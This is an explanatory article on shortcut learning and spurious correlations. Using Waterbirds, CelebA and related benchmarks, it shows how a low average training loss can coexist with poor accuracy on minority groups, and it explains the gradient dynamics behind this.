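# Why a converged training loss can hide falling accuracy on a subgroup

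## Training loss, groups and the two ways a proxy enters supervision

Training loss is a machine-learning model's average penalty on its training examples. A low, steady loss means that the model's outputs agree with the labels on those examples, but the model may not predict what its developers wanted. In many datasets, an easy cue usually matches the intended answer but differs from it in a particular kind of case, or the labels are mostly right but consistently wrong in such a case. A model can fit this data almost perfectly and still fail on new cases of that kind. Much of the research on this problem concerns image and text classifiers, where failures are easy to count.

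### What the loss measures

Supervised training uses pairs of an input, such as a photograph, and a label, such as the name of the animal in it. The model is a function with many adjustable parameters that gives a probability to every possible label for each input. A loss function turns that output into a penalty. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the recorded label. The penalty is 0.01 if that probability is 0.99, 0.69 if it is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. An example therefore adds a lot to the loss when the model confidently disagrees with its label, and almost nothing when the model confidently agrees.

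The training loss is the mean of these penalties over all *n* examples:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its recorded label, $f_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ the penalty. Training lowers $L$ in small steps. At each step an algorithm takes a batch of examples, computes a small change to the parameters that would reduce the penalty on them, and applies it. One pass through all the examples is an epoch, and a run may last one epoch or several hundred. Statisticians call this procedure empirical risk minimisation (ERM), where "risk" means expected loss.

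A run has converged once its loss no longer falls appreciably, and for large networks this often happens near zero. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained standard image and language models to losses between roughly 0.01 and 0.0001, depending on the dataset. A model with a loss of 0.0001 gives the recorded label a probability of about 0.9999 on a typical training example.

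Developers want a model to work on new cases, so they keep some examples out of training. They use the validation set to choose between models and settings, and the test set for the final score. Usually they split the data at random, so that the training, validation and test sets come from the same distribution, meaning the same way of producing examples and the same mix of cases. A good test score then rules out that the model has only fitted accidents of individual training examples, but the model may still rely on a regularity that runs through the whole collection, because the test set contains that regularity too.

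In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a toy experiment in which they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were elsewhere, so it had learned location. Classifying by shape or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would also have worked on the training pictures and on test pictures with the same layout, so accuracy on those pictures could not show which of the three rules the network had learned.

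### Waterbirds and three other benchmarks

The running example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built to study exactly this situation. They took photographs of birds and labelled seabirds and waterfowl (gulls, terns, mallards, grebes and so on) as waterbirds, and every other species as a landbird. Then they cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background, either ocean or lake on the one hand, or bamboo or broadleaf forest on the other. In the training set 95% of the waterbirds went onto water and 95% of the landbirds onto land. That gave 4,795 training images:

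| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" for a water background and "landbird" for a land background is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95.0%, and wrong on the other 240. A land background goes with a landbird 98.4% of the time, but a water background goes with a waterbird only 85.2% of the time, because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one.

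The intended target is what the trainer wants the model to predict, here the kind of bird. The core feature is the part of the input that determines that target, here the bird's appearance. The background is a spurious attribute because it correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. A proxy is a cue in the input, or the recorded label itself, that matches the intended target in most cases and differs from it in a consistent way in the rest.

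Three other datasets recur in this literature. In CelebA, the model must classify photographs of celebrities as blond or not blond. Gender is the spurious attribute, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In CivilComments, the model must classify online comments as toxic or not, and the spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions a gender, religion, race or sexual orientation. In MultiNLI, the model must decide whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious attribute is the presence of words such as "never" and "nothing" in the second sentence, which are more common in contradictions, partly because of how crowdworkers wrote the pairs.

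These are convenient test beds, but Waterbirds and CelebA in particular are simple. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023) objects that each has just two classes, two groups per class, and a spurious feature that networks learn very early in training. Results on them may not carry over to data with many overlapping cues.

### Groups and worst-group accuracy

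A group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious attribute. Waterbirds has four groups, one for each cell of the table. Groups on which the proxy gives the right answer are called majority groups (landbirds on land and waterbirds on water), and the others are called minority groups. Minority groups are usually small, but not always. In the version of CivilComments that LaBonte and colleagues use, harmless comments that mention an identity count as a minority group and make up a third of the training data.

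Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the groups, normally on test data. The matching quantity for the loss is

$$L_{\text{worst}}(\theta)=\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group *g*. The background rule scores 95.0% on average over the training set and 0% on its worst group.

Real networks are less extreme than that rule, but the gap is still large. Sagawa and colleagues trained models by ERM until they correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group. On test data, the average and worst-group accuracies were 97.3% and 60.0% on Waterbirds, 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA, and 82.5% and 65.7% on MultiNLI. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports accuracy by group for a single training run of a more recent Waterbirds model: 99.7% for landbirds on land, 93.6%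 for waterbirds on water, 77.8% for landbirds on water and 57.3% for waterbirds on land.

Average accuracy on Waterbirds depends on how the groups are weighted. The training set is skewed, but Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets, so that the rare groups would have enough images for a reliable score. When they reported an average, they weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. Kumar reports an overall accuracy of 85.8%, which matches a plain average over the balanced test images. Weighting the same model's four group scores by the training counts gives about 97.0%. A developer would see the higher figure on a test set that kept the training mix, and the 57.3% barely lowers it.

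*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) extends the scheme of labels, attributes and groups from classifiers to language-model agents that choose between tools. In the paper's training data, a pair of answer tags accompanies factual questions, which the agent typically solves by web search, while mathematics questions require a Python interpreter. When the tags appear on a mathematics question at test time, the agent calls the search tool even though the question requires running code.

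### Where the idea comes from

People noticed the pattern in animals long before anyone trained a deep network. The standard example is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. Geirhos and colleagues add a story, from a personal communication, about rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. Comparative psychologists call this unintended cue learning. Machine learning researchers have studied related problems under names such as dataset bias and covariate shift.

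Most of the current vocabulary for this subject comes from two papers. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues made worst-group accuracy the quantity to report and supplied benchmarks for it. A year later, Geirhos and colleagues grouped previously scattered cases under the name shortcut learning. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In their taxonomy, only some of all possible rules fit the training data, and only some of those also succeed on test data from the same distribution. Shortcuts are the rules in this last set that fail when the distribution changes.

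Researchers still use several names for this failure. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that researchers on shortcut learning, simplicity bias, the Clever Hans effect and distributionally robust optimisation (training against the worst case over a set of possible distributions) share a goal but mostly cite work from their own community.

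### A correlated attribute or a wrong label

A proxy can get into training data through the inputs or through the labels, and the difference matters for nearly everything that follows.

A proxy can enter through the inputs, as an attribute correlated with the label. In Waterbirds, as its makers describe it, every label is correct, but the background also predicts the label well. Geirhos and colleagues also discuss a medical example, a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. It did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that technicians place in the image, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. This can happen even when every diagnosis is correct.

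When a label is wrong, the record itself differs from the intended target, and it does so in an identifiable kind of case. Waterbirds contains an example. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that the original script assigned labels by searching species names for strings of letters, so "tern" matched "Western". As a result, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee, both land species, were labeled as waterbirds. Matching whole words instead lowers the share of waterbirds from about 23% to 21.1%. LaBonte and colleagues note that the dataset is known to contain incorrect labels but use the uncorrected version, as is standard. The table above therefore counts recorded labels, and some of the 1,113 birds labeled as waterbirds are not waterbirds.

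Human judgement can produce the same kind of error on a larger scale. Amazon developed a hiring tool that learned from previous human decisions and was biased towards men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college. Geirhos and colleagues treat this as a shortcut. But if the earlier recruiters had favoured men, the labels were already biased, and a model that reproduced those decisions perfectly would have been biased without taking any shortcut.

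In either case, the formula for the loss $L$ contains the inputs, the parameters and the recorded labels $y$, but not the intended target $y^*$.

With a correlated attribute, $y$ and $y^*$ coincide on every training example, so a model that had learned the intended rule could reach a loss near zero, but so could many other models. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which of them training finds. In Waterbirds, the 240 exceptions would each add to the loss of a model that relied on background alone. A network can remove that added loss by learning to recognise birds or by memorising the 240 images, and the training loss falls in the same way in both cases. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations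 in Machine Learning*, observe that ERM does not treat the spurious attribute separately, because it compares outputs with labels regardless of which part of the input the outputs depend on.

It is hard to fix this by writing "use no spurious attributes" into the objective, because spuriousness depends partly on what the developer wants. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, but Bell and Wang found that machine-learning papers seldom use the word that way. In their example, the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but someone who only wants to predict the tide could reasonably use the brightness. The training data cannot show whether such a cue is acceptable.

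A wrong label is worse in one respect, because the intended rule is no longer among the rules with the lowest loss. Suppose a network has learned what a meadowlark is and gives "landbird" a probability of 0.99. On a meadowlark labelled as a waterbird, its loss is 4.6. If it predicted "waterbird" with the same confidence, its loss would be 0.01. Minimising the loss therefore pushes the network away from the intended answer on these birds, and a test set labelled by the same script would count the error as correct.

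The data alone do not always show which of the two cases applies. In the CivilComments training set, 16.4% of the comments that mention an identity are labeled "toxic", against 7.9% of the others. According to *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection that includes this version of the data, each label is the majority vote of at least ten crowdworkers. If the crowdworkers judged every comment fairly, the mention of an identity is a correlated attribute. If they flagged harmless comments because of the mention, some of the difference is label error. Either could have produced these percentages, so someone would have to read the comments to find out which did.

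## How an average loss can fall while a subgroup gets worse

The training loss gives every example the same weight, so a group's influence on it depends on the group's size. If $\pi_g$ is the share of training examples in group *g*, and $L_g$ is the mean loss within that group, then

$$L(\theta)=\sum_g \pi_g\,L_g(\theta)$$

In Waterbirds the weights are 0.730 for landbirds on land, 0.220 for waterbirds on water, 0.038 for landbirds on water and 0.012 for waterbirds on land. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, write the training distribution as the same kind of mixture. They point out that rare groups contribute little to the average loss, so ERM can do well overall and badly on those groups. Groups with small weights still affect the trained model, though. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 74.9% for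 ERM models trained on all of Waterbirds, and 33.4% for models trained without the 240 minority images.

### The condition

Suppose there are only two groups, a minority with share $\pi$ and a majority with the rest. Over some stretch of training the majority's mean loss falls by *d* and the minority's rises by *r*. The average changes by $\pi r-(1-\pi)d$, so it falls whenever

$$r<\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,d$$

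With a 5% minority, the ratio on the right is 0.95/0.05 = 19. If the majority's loss falls by 0.1, the minority's can rise by anything less than 1.9 and the average loss will still fall. A minority that makes up a third of the data affects the average much more, because the ratio is then only 2. The smallest group that Sagawa and colleagues define in MultiNLI (sentences that follow from their partner but contain a negation word) has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, so its loss could rise by almost 135 times the fall in the loss on the other examples while the average still fell.

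### Waterbirds in numbers

The following figures are arithmetic on the Waterbirds training counts, not measurements from a trained network. They compare two predictors.

One predictor gives every image the same probabilities, 76.8% for landbird and 23.2% for waterbird. These are the class frequencies in the training set, and no other fixed pair of probabilities has a lower average loss. The other predictor uses only the background. It gives "landbird" 98.4% on a land background and "waterbird" 85.2% on a water background, the best any predictor can do from the background alone. Losses are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

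| Group | Loss from class frequencies | Loss from background | Change in contribution to the average | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.264 | 0.016 | −0.181 | 100% → 100% |
| Waterbird on water | 1.461 | 0.160 | −0.287 | 0% → 100% |
| Landbird on water | 0.264 | 1.909 | +0.063 | 100% → 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 1.461 | 4.150 | +0.031 | 0% → 0% |
| All images | 0.542 | 0.169 | −0.373 | 76.8% → 95.0% |

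For a landbird on water, the first predictor gives the correct label a probability of 0.768, for a loss of 0.264. The second gives it a probability of 184/1,241, or 0.148, for a loss of 1.909. The first predictor classifies all 184 of these birds correctly and the second misclassifies them all, even though the second's average loss is more than two thirds lower and its average accuracy is 18 points higher.

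The mean loss on the 240 minority images rises by 1.888, from 0.543 to 2.432, while the majority's mean loss falls by 0.492. The minority's rise is 3.8 times the majority's fall, but because the minority is only 5% of the images, the overall average would fall for any rise less than 19 times the majority's fall. Afterwards the minority accounts for 72% of the remaining loss, so most of the possible further improvement is in those 240 images.

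Worst-group accuracy would stay at 0% through this step, because every waterbird is misclassified before it and every minority image is misclassified after it.

A real network moves gradually between these predictors and usually learns something about birds along the way. But *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves that a simplified two-layer convolutional network passes through the second state under gradient descent. After a certain number of steps, its test accuracy equals the majority's share of the data, and its worst-group accuracy is zero.

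### When a training step makes the minority worse

The 19-to-1 condition only tells us which trades would lower the average. Whether training makes such a trade depends on the gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a loss fastest, and training moves the opposite way. Write $g_{\text{maj}}$ and $g_{\text{min}}$ for the gradients of the majority's and the minority's mean loss. A small step of size $\eta$ then changes the minority's loss by roughly

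$$-\eta\left(\pi\,\lVert g_{\text{min}}\rVert^2+(1-\pi)\,g_{\text{min}}\cdot g_{\text{maj}}\right)$$

The first term always lowers the minority's loss. The second term, which is weighted by the majority's share of the data, raises it if the two gradients point in opposing directions. With a 5% minority and gradients of equal length, the minority's loss rises when the angle between the gradients exceeds about 93 degrees (a cosine below −1/19), so even a slight conflict is enough. As the model fits the majority, however, the majority's gradient shrinks, and the first term eventually outweighs the second.

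The minority's loss should therefore rise at first, then fall once the majority's loss is nearly zero. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) observed this pattern in *Learning from Failure*, using images of digits in which colour correlated with the digit and images of objects in which the type of visual corruption correlated with the object. The loss on examples that fitted the proxy quickly dropped towards zero. The loss on the exceptions rose at first and began to fall only when the other loss was near zero.

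Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove that in an idealised network with two classes, the majority's loss is below log 2 (0.693) and the minority's is above it for some time after training starts. A model that gives both classes equal probability has a loss of log 2, so on the minority the network is doing worse than if it had learned nothing. The proof assumes that the spurious feature is strong enough relative to the core feature to outweigh the examples that contradict it.

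Language models show the same kind of cancellation between individual predictions. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, trained models with 14 million to 472 million parameters and tracked the loss on each token (a word or piece of a word). If $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in token *i*'s loss between two points in training, they measure cancellation as

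$$D=1-\frac{\left|\sum_i\Delta\ell_i\right|}{\sum_i\left|\Delta\ell_i\right|}$$

This value is 0 if every token's loss moves in the same direction and 1 if the gains and losses cancel exactly. For the Waterbirds step above, it is 0.34. In the language models, it rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 early in training, around the point where the loss abruptly starts falling more slowly. At 0.95, increases make up about 47% of the total absolute change in token losses, but the average still falls. I would not conclude from that number alone that a subgroup is being neglected, since different tokens may be getting worse at different times.

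*Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (2023) describes a way to look for more stable patterns by picking out the training images whose loss rose or fell the most at each step. These images often form groups that share an obvious visual feature, and their effect on the aggregate figures is hard to see.

### Loss and accuracy

Accuracy depends only on which side of a threshold each prediction falls (a probability of 0.5 when there are two classes). Loss depends on the probability itself, so it keeps falling as the model becomes more confident about examples it already gets right.

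Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.51 to the correct label for each of 17 examples. If it then raises that probability to 0.99 for one example and lowers it to 0.49 for the other 16, the increase reduces the total loss by 0.663, while the 16 decreases together add 0.640. The average loss falls, but accuracy drops from 100% to 6%.

Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as a classifier becomes more confident in its correct predictions. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear classifiers on data that such a classifier can separate perfectly. Long after the classifier stops making training errors, gradient descent continues to move its boundary slowly towards the position with the widest margin between the classes. This can be useful even while validation loss is rising, but the falling training loss no longer reflects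 any change in training accuracy.

Training accuracy can drop while the loss improves. Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026), in *The Accuracy Well*, trained networks from very small initial weights on standard image datasets. Accuracy rose early, when the loss had hardly moved, then fell, and was usually lowest around the time the loss began to drop noticeably. It recovered much later. On a synthetic task, where the network had to learn a random mapping between symbols, some narrow networks never regained their early accuracy despite a far lower loss. The effect depends on small initial weights and does not appear in every model. Accuracy was measured over all examples, so the result concerns the gap between loss and accuracy, not subgroups in particular.

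*Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) reports a more ordinary case from a small image-classification experiment. Between epochs 6 and 9, the training loss fell by more than 60% while validation accuracy slipped from 74.77% to 73.60%, a small drop that was not visible in the training curve.

Loss can also rise while accuracy improves. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) compares saved versions of a model on data unlike its training data. The version with the best accuracy had one of the worst perplexities (the exponential of the mean loss), because the model had also become more confident in its mistakes. *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (2024) reports the same effect within a minority. In a classifier that the researchers had deliberately made to follow the proxy, accuracy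 and cross-entropy on the exceptions rose together during training. Cross-entropy rose because, on the exceptions the classifier still got wrong, the probability it gave the correct label fell towards zero, where the loss has no upper limit. A rising minority loss is therefore a reason to check the minority's accuracy, but it can't replace that check.

### Three states behind one curve

A flattened loss curve has the same shape whether the model is still getting worse on the minority while improving on the majority, has memorised the minority examples, or has fitted incorrect labels on them.

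Sacrifice is the easiest to detect when the training loss is computed separately for each group, because the minority's loss is high and the majority's is low. Sagawa and colleagues produced it by adding a strong penalty on large parameters, which stopped the network from fitting all the training data. On Waterbirds, ERM then classified 97.6% of the training images correctly on average, but only 35.7% of those in the worst group. Its accuracy on that group's test images was 21.3%.

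Training can also stall while the model still makes errors because gradients cancel. Bui and Wang (2026), in *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications*, examined a failed run in which a pretrained language model was fine-tuned for binary classification. The gradients from correctly and wrongly classified examples opposed each other in 90% of the steps, and the combined gradient was close to zero for most of the run. The loss stopped falling, and the model ended up giving the same answer to every input, which is a cruder failure than neglecting a minority.

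The value at which the average loss levels off limits how many examples the model can be misclassifying. With two classes, a misclassified example has a loss of at least 0.69, because the model gives its correct label a probability of at most 0.5. If the average loss on Waterbirds is 0.0001, the losses on all 4,795 images add up to 0.48, so the model cannot have misclassified any of them. If the average is 0.01, they add up to 48, which is enough for 69 narrow mistakes. The model could then be wrong on all 56 waterbirds on land, even though both averages would look like zero on most plots.

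If the model has memorised the minority examples by fitting details peculiar to each, the training loss is close to zero in every group. Kumar notes that after convergence the loss no longer separates the exceptions from the rest. The failure on the minority appears only on new images, as it did with Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary Waterbirds model. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) also finds almost no gap between training and test accuracy for the majority groups and a much larger one for the minority groups.

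If the model has fitted wrong labels, the training loss is again close to zero in every group, because each $L_g$ uses the recorded labels. The loss would be high only if someone recomputed it with corrected labels. This is possible for Waterbirds, where *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on a version with corrected labels.

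Wrong labels can also put examples in the wrong group, since a group is partly defined by its label. A Western Meadowlark on a forest background, mislabeled as a waterbird, counts as a waterbird on land. Until the model fits that label, the bird adds a large loss to that group and looks like a sacrificed example, even though "landbird" is the right answer.

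## Why training picks up the proxy first

Many networks would fit the Waterbirds training set, including some that ignore the background. Gradient descent starts from small random weights and, at each step, changes every weight according to how much a small change would lower the current loss, without comparing the networks it could end up with. A cue that lowers the loss quickly therefore gains influence early, even if another cue would make a better classifier in the end. Once the network can classify most examples from that cue, those examples add little to the gradient, and the network learns everything else more slowly.

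### Two cues in a linear model

A model with two inputs is enough to show this. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1, and let the spurious attribute *a* equal *y* on majority examples and −*y* on minority examples. The core input has size *c* and the sign of *y*, and the proxy input has size *s* and the sign of *a*. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and predicts +1 if the sum is positive. From here on, λ is the minority's share of the data, which earlier formulas called π.

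With cross-entropy, an example's effect on the gradient is proportional to 1 − *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gives the recorded label. An example with *q* = 0.99 has a fiftieth of the effect of an example with *q* = 0.5. Raising the core weight lowers the loss on every example, whereas raising the proxy weight lowers it on the majority and raises it on the minority. The two weights therefore grow at these rates:

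$$\text{core: } c\,\big[(1-\lambda)(1-q_{\text{maj}})+\lambda(1-q_{\text{min}})\big]$$

$$\text{proxy: } s\,\big[(1-\lambda)(1-q_{\text{maj}})-\lambda(1-q_{\text{min}})\big]$$

If both weights start at zero, *q* is 0.5 everywhere, so the core weight grows at a rate of *c*/2 and the proxy weight at *s*(1 − 2λ)/2. Each weight is multiplied by its input, so the contributions to the output grow in proportion to *c*² and *s*²(1 − 2λ). With a 5% minority, the proxy is wrong on one example in twenty and 1 − 2λ is 0.9, so the proxy's contribution grows faster than the core's if *s*² exceeds *c*² by more than about 11%.

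The next table gives the two rates, calculated rather than measured, for λ = 0.05 and *c* = *s* = 1 when the model relies only on the proxy.

| Probability of the recorded label (majority / minority) | Growth rate of core weight | Growth rate of proxy weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.230 | 0.150 |
| 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.095 | 0 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.059 | −0.040 |

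By the time the model gives majority labels a probability of 0.95, the core weight is growing at less than a fifth of its initial rate, and half of that remaining growth comes from the 5% of examples in the minority. The majority images show birds too, but the model already classifies them correctly from the background, so learning about birds would barely lower their loss. Researchers call this gradient starvation.

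The proxy weight stops growing when the model's confidence in the proxy matches how often the proxy is right. That is the best a model can do with the proxy alone, like the background predictor in the Waterbirds arithmetic. The core weight is still growing slowly at that point, and in this small model it eventually dominates. Soudry and colleagues showed that gradient descent on separable data moves towards the widest margin between the two classes, and here that margin comes from using the core input alone. Starvation in a linear model therefore delays reliance on the core input, although the delay may outlast the training run.

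### When the minority's loss rises at the start

The early rise in minority loss that Fazla and Hashemi proved depends on a similar condition. They write α for the majority's share of the data, and $\beta^c$ and $\beta^s$ for the strengths of the core and spurious features, which correspond to *c*² and *s*² in the linear model. Averaged over random starting weights, the network's output is zero before training, which gives every example a loss of log 2 under their definition. The margin of an example is the output multiplied by its label, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. At the start of training the margins change at these rates:

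$$\text{majority: }\tfrac12\big[\beta^c+\beta^s(2\alpha-1)\big]\qquad\text{minority: }\tfrac12\big[\beta^c-\beta^s(2\alpha-1)\big]$$

The majority's margin always rises. The minority's margin falls, and its loss climbs above log 2, when

$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1)>\beta^c$$

When the minority makes up 5% of the data, its margin shrinks at the start of training if the spurious feature is more than 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. This threshold rises to 2 for a minority of one quarter and 3 for a minority of one third. For example, with a 5% minority, a core strength of 1 and a spurious strength of 3, the majority's margin initially changes at a rate of 1.85 and the minority's at −0.85.

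The theorem assumes a network so wide that its response to each training example stays fixed during training, with separate parameters for the core and spurious features. Fazla and Hashemi also trained a linear model on synthetic data with inputs of sizes $\beta^c$ and $\beta^s$, and report that it behaved differently depending on whether the condition held. But in a linear model, whether the minority's loss rises at first depends on the squares of the input sizes, so the experiment supports the general form of the condition but not the exact boundary.

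In a second version of the theory, each example has its own feature strengths, so the loss initially rises for some minority examples and falls for others. For example, the loss on an image of a waterbird with a distinctive shape in front of an indistinct forest could fall from the first step while the average loss of its group rises.

Fazla and Hashemi also looked for the difference in learning speed in a real network, a ResNet-50 (a standard image classifier) trained on Waterbirds. Every few epochs, they recorded its average output for images of landbirds on land, using the whole image, the bird alone, and the background alone. The output for the background settled much sooner than the output for the bird. This is direct evidence that the network learned the background first, although it covers only the largest group.

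Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits whose colour usually matches their label, shows the effect in each group's loss. In a widely used version with two classes, the label records whether the digit is below five. When an ordinary classifier trains on this version, its loss on images whose colour matches the label drops quickly. Its loss on the other images rises during the first epochs and falls only later, when the network begins to overfit. Nam and colleagues saw the same rise and fall on their own coloured digits.

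However, this version of Colored MNIST is a poor test of whether networks prefer simple cues. A random quarter of its labels contradict the digit, so shape predicts the recorded label 75% of the time, while colour predicts it 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the part of the training set. A network would therefore learn colour first even if shape were just as easy to learn. Because of the label errors, recognising digits also cannot bring the loss close to zero, so much of the later fall in loss must come from memorisation.

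### Simplicity bias

Networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, which is known as simplicity bias. Many researchers think this bias helps explain why large networks generalise well, since a simple rule that fits the data is often right. But when the data contains a proxy, a simple rule that fits may be wrong because it relies on the proxy.

"Simple" needs a definition before anyone can test this. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, supply one for a network with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss. They treat each image as the sum of a core feature, a spurious feature and noise, and build on an earlier proof that such a network behaves almost like a linear model in its first steps. During that period the contributions of the two features to the output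 for a class grow in proportion to

$$\text{core: }\lVert v_c\rVert^2\,\frac{n_c}{n}\qquad\text{spurious: }\lVert v_s\rVert^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}$$

Here $\lVert v_c\rVert$ and $\lVert v_s\rVert$ are the sizes of the features, $n_c$ is the number of examples in the class, and $n_{c,s}$ and $n_{c',s}$ are the numbers of examples with the spurious feature inside and outside the class. The Waterbirds training set has 1,113 waterbirds. A water background appears behind 1,057 of them and behind 184 landbirds, a difference of 873. By this formula, a water background would contribute as much as the waterbird feature if its squared size were 1.27 times as large. For land backgrounds and landbirds, the figure is only 1.07, because a land background is a more reliable sign of its class.

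Yang and colleagues then consider how much each feature varies relative to its size. A feature that looks nearly the same in every image has a low noise-to-signal ratio, and the network finds it simple to learn. Suppose the classes are balanced and the minority groups are very small. At a certain point later in early training, the core feature's contribution to the output on a majority example is at most about

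$$\sqrt2\,\frac{R_s}{R_c}$$

where $R_s$ and $R_c$ are the noise-to-signal ratios of the spurious and core features. If the core feature is ten times as variable as the spurious one, its contribution is at most 0.14, compared with a target output of 1. The network then classifies the majority almost entirely from the spurious feature, even if the core feature predicts the class better.

Yang and colleagues observed this in LeNet-5, a small image classifier, on a version of Colored MNIST in which each class usually has its own colour. Up to the second epoch, colour almost completely determined the output on majority images. In *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023), Deng and colleagues had proved a related result for the simplified convolutional network that at one stage classifies only the majority correctly.

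A proof based on a nearly linear network doesn't account for core features that depend on several parts of the input in combination, as real ones may. A network's features also change during training, which Fazla and Hashemi's fixed-response assumption rules out. A more recent proof accounts for both complications in one small problem.

### XOR with a shortcut

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies inputs made of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). The third number equals the label on a fraction 1 − λ of the examples and has the opposite sign on the rest. The remaining numbers are random. Every label is correct, so a network that computed XOR would never make a mistake.

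XOR is difficult because neither of the first two numbers predicts the label on its own. A network has to learn how they combine, whereas it can use the third number directly.

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise, followed by a layer of output weights. Training adjusts both layers together and uses a fresh batch of examples at every step. The network therefore cannot memorise examples, and its training loss is a fair estimate of its loss on new data from the same source.

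Each hidden unit has a weight on the third number and an output weight. If the two have the same sign, the unit passes the proxy's prediction on to the output. The starting weights are random, so the signs differ in many units at first. During a very short first phase, Phase Ia, the signs come to match in every unit. This takes about $\sqrt{\log d/d}\,/\eta$ steps, where η is the learning rate.

In Phase Ib the proxy weights grow exponentially. The XOR weights also grow, and nothing suppresses them yet, but they start at a large disadvantage. The gradient on a proxy weight is roughly proportional to 1/2 − λ however small that weight is. A hidden unit can learn XOR only from examples where the first two numbers determine whether the unit is active, and while its weights on them are small, the random numbers nearly always determine this instead. In the proof, the constant addition to the XOR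 weights at each step is smaller than the proxy's by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, apart from logarithmic terms, which is 10 for *d* = 100 and 100 for *d* = 10,000. By the end of this phase, after about $\log\log d/\eta$ steps, the network's answer matches the third number on almost every input.

Phase II takes up most of the run. The margins are now about equal and opposite, near +γ on the majority and −γ on the minority. The change in a proxy weight *w* at each step is roughly

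$$\eta\,w\,\big(1-\lambda-\psi(\gamma)\big),\qquad \psi(\gamma)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma}}$$

Here $\psi(\gamma)$ is the probability that the network assigns to the proxy's answer. The proxy weight grows until this probability reaches 1 − λ, the same balance point as in the linear model. Its growth slows because the network already predicts the majority with high confidence. For the same reason, the main growth term for the XOR weights shrinks by a factor of about $e^{-\gamma}$ while these weights are still much smaller than the proxy weight, so the network learns less about XOR as the proxy weight grows.

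The theorem requires suitable ranges for the learning rate, the number of hidden units, the starting weights and the batch size, and also requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log *d*. There is then a large constant *C* such that, with probability at least $1-d^{-C}$, training ends with

$$\text{majority accuracy}\ge 1-d^{-C}\qquad\text{minority accuracy}\le d^{-C}$$

As *d* grows, majority accuracy tends to 1 and minority accuracy to 0. Random guessing would get half of the minority right.

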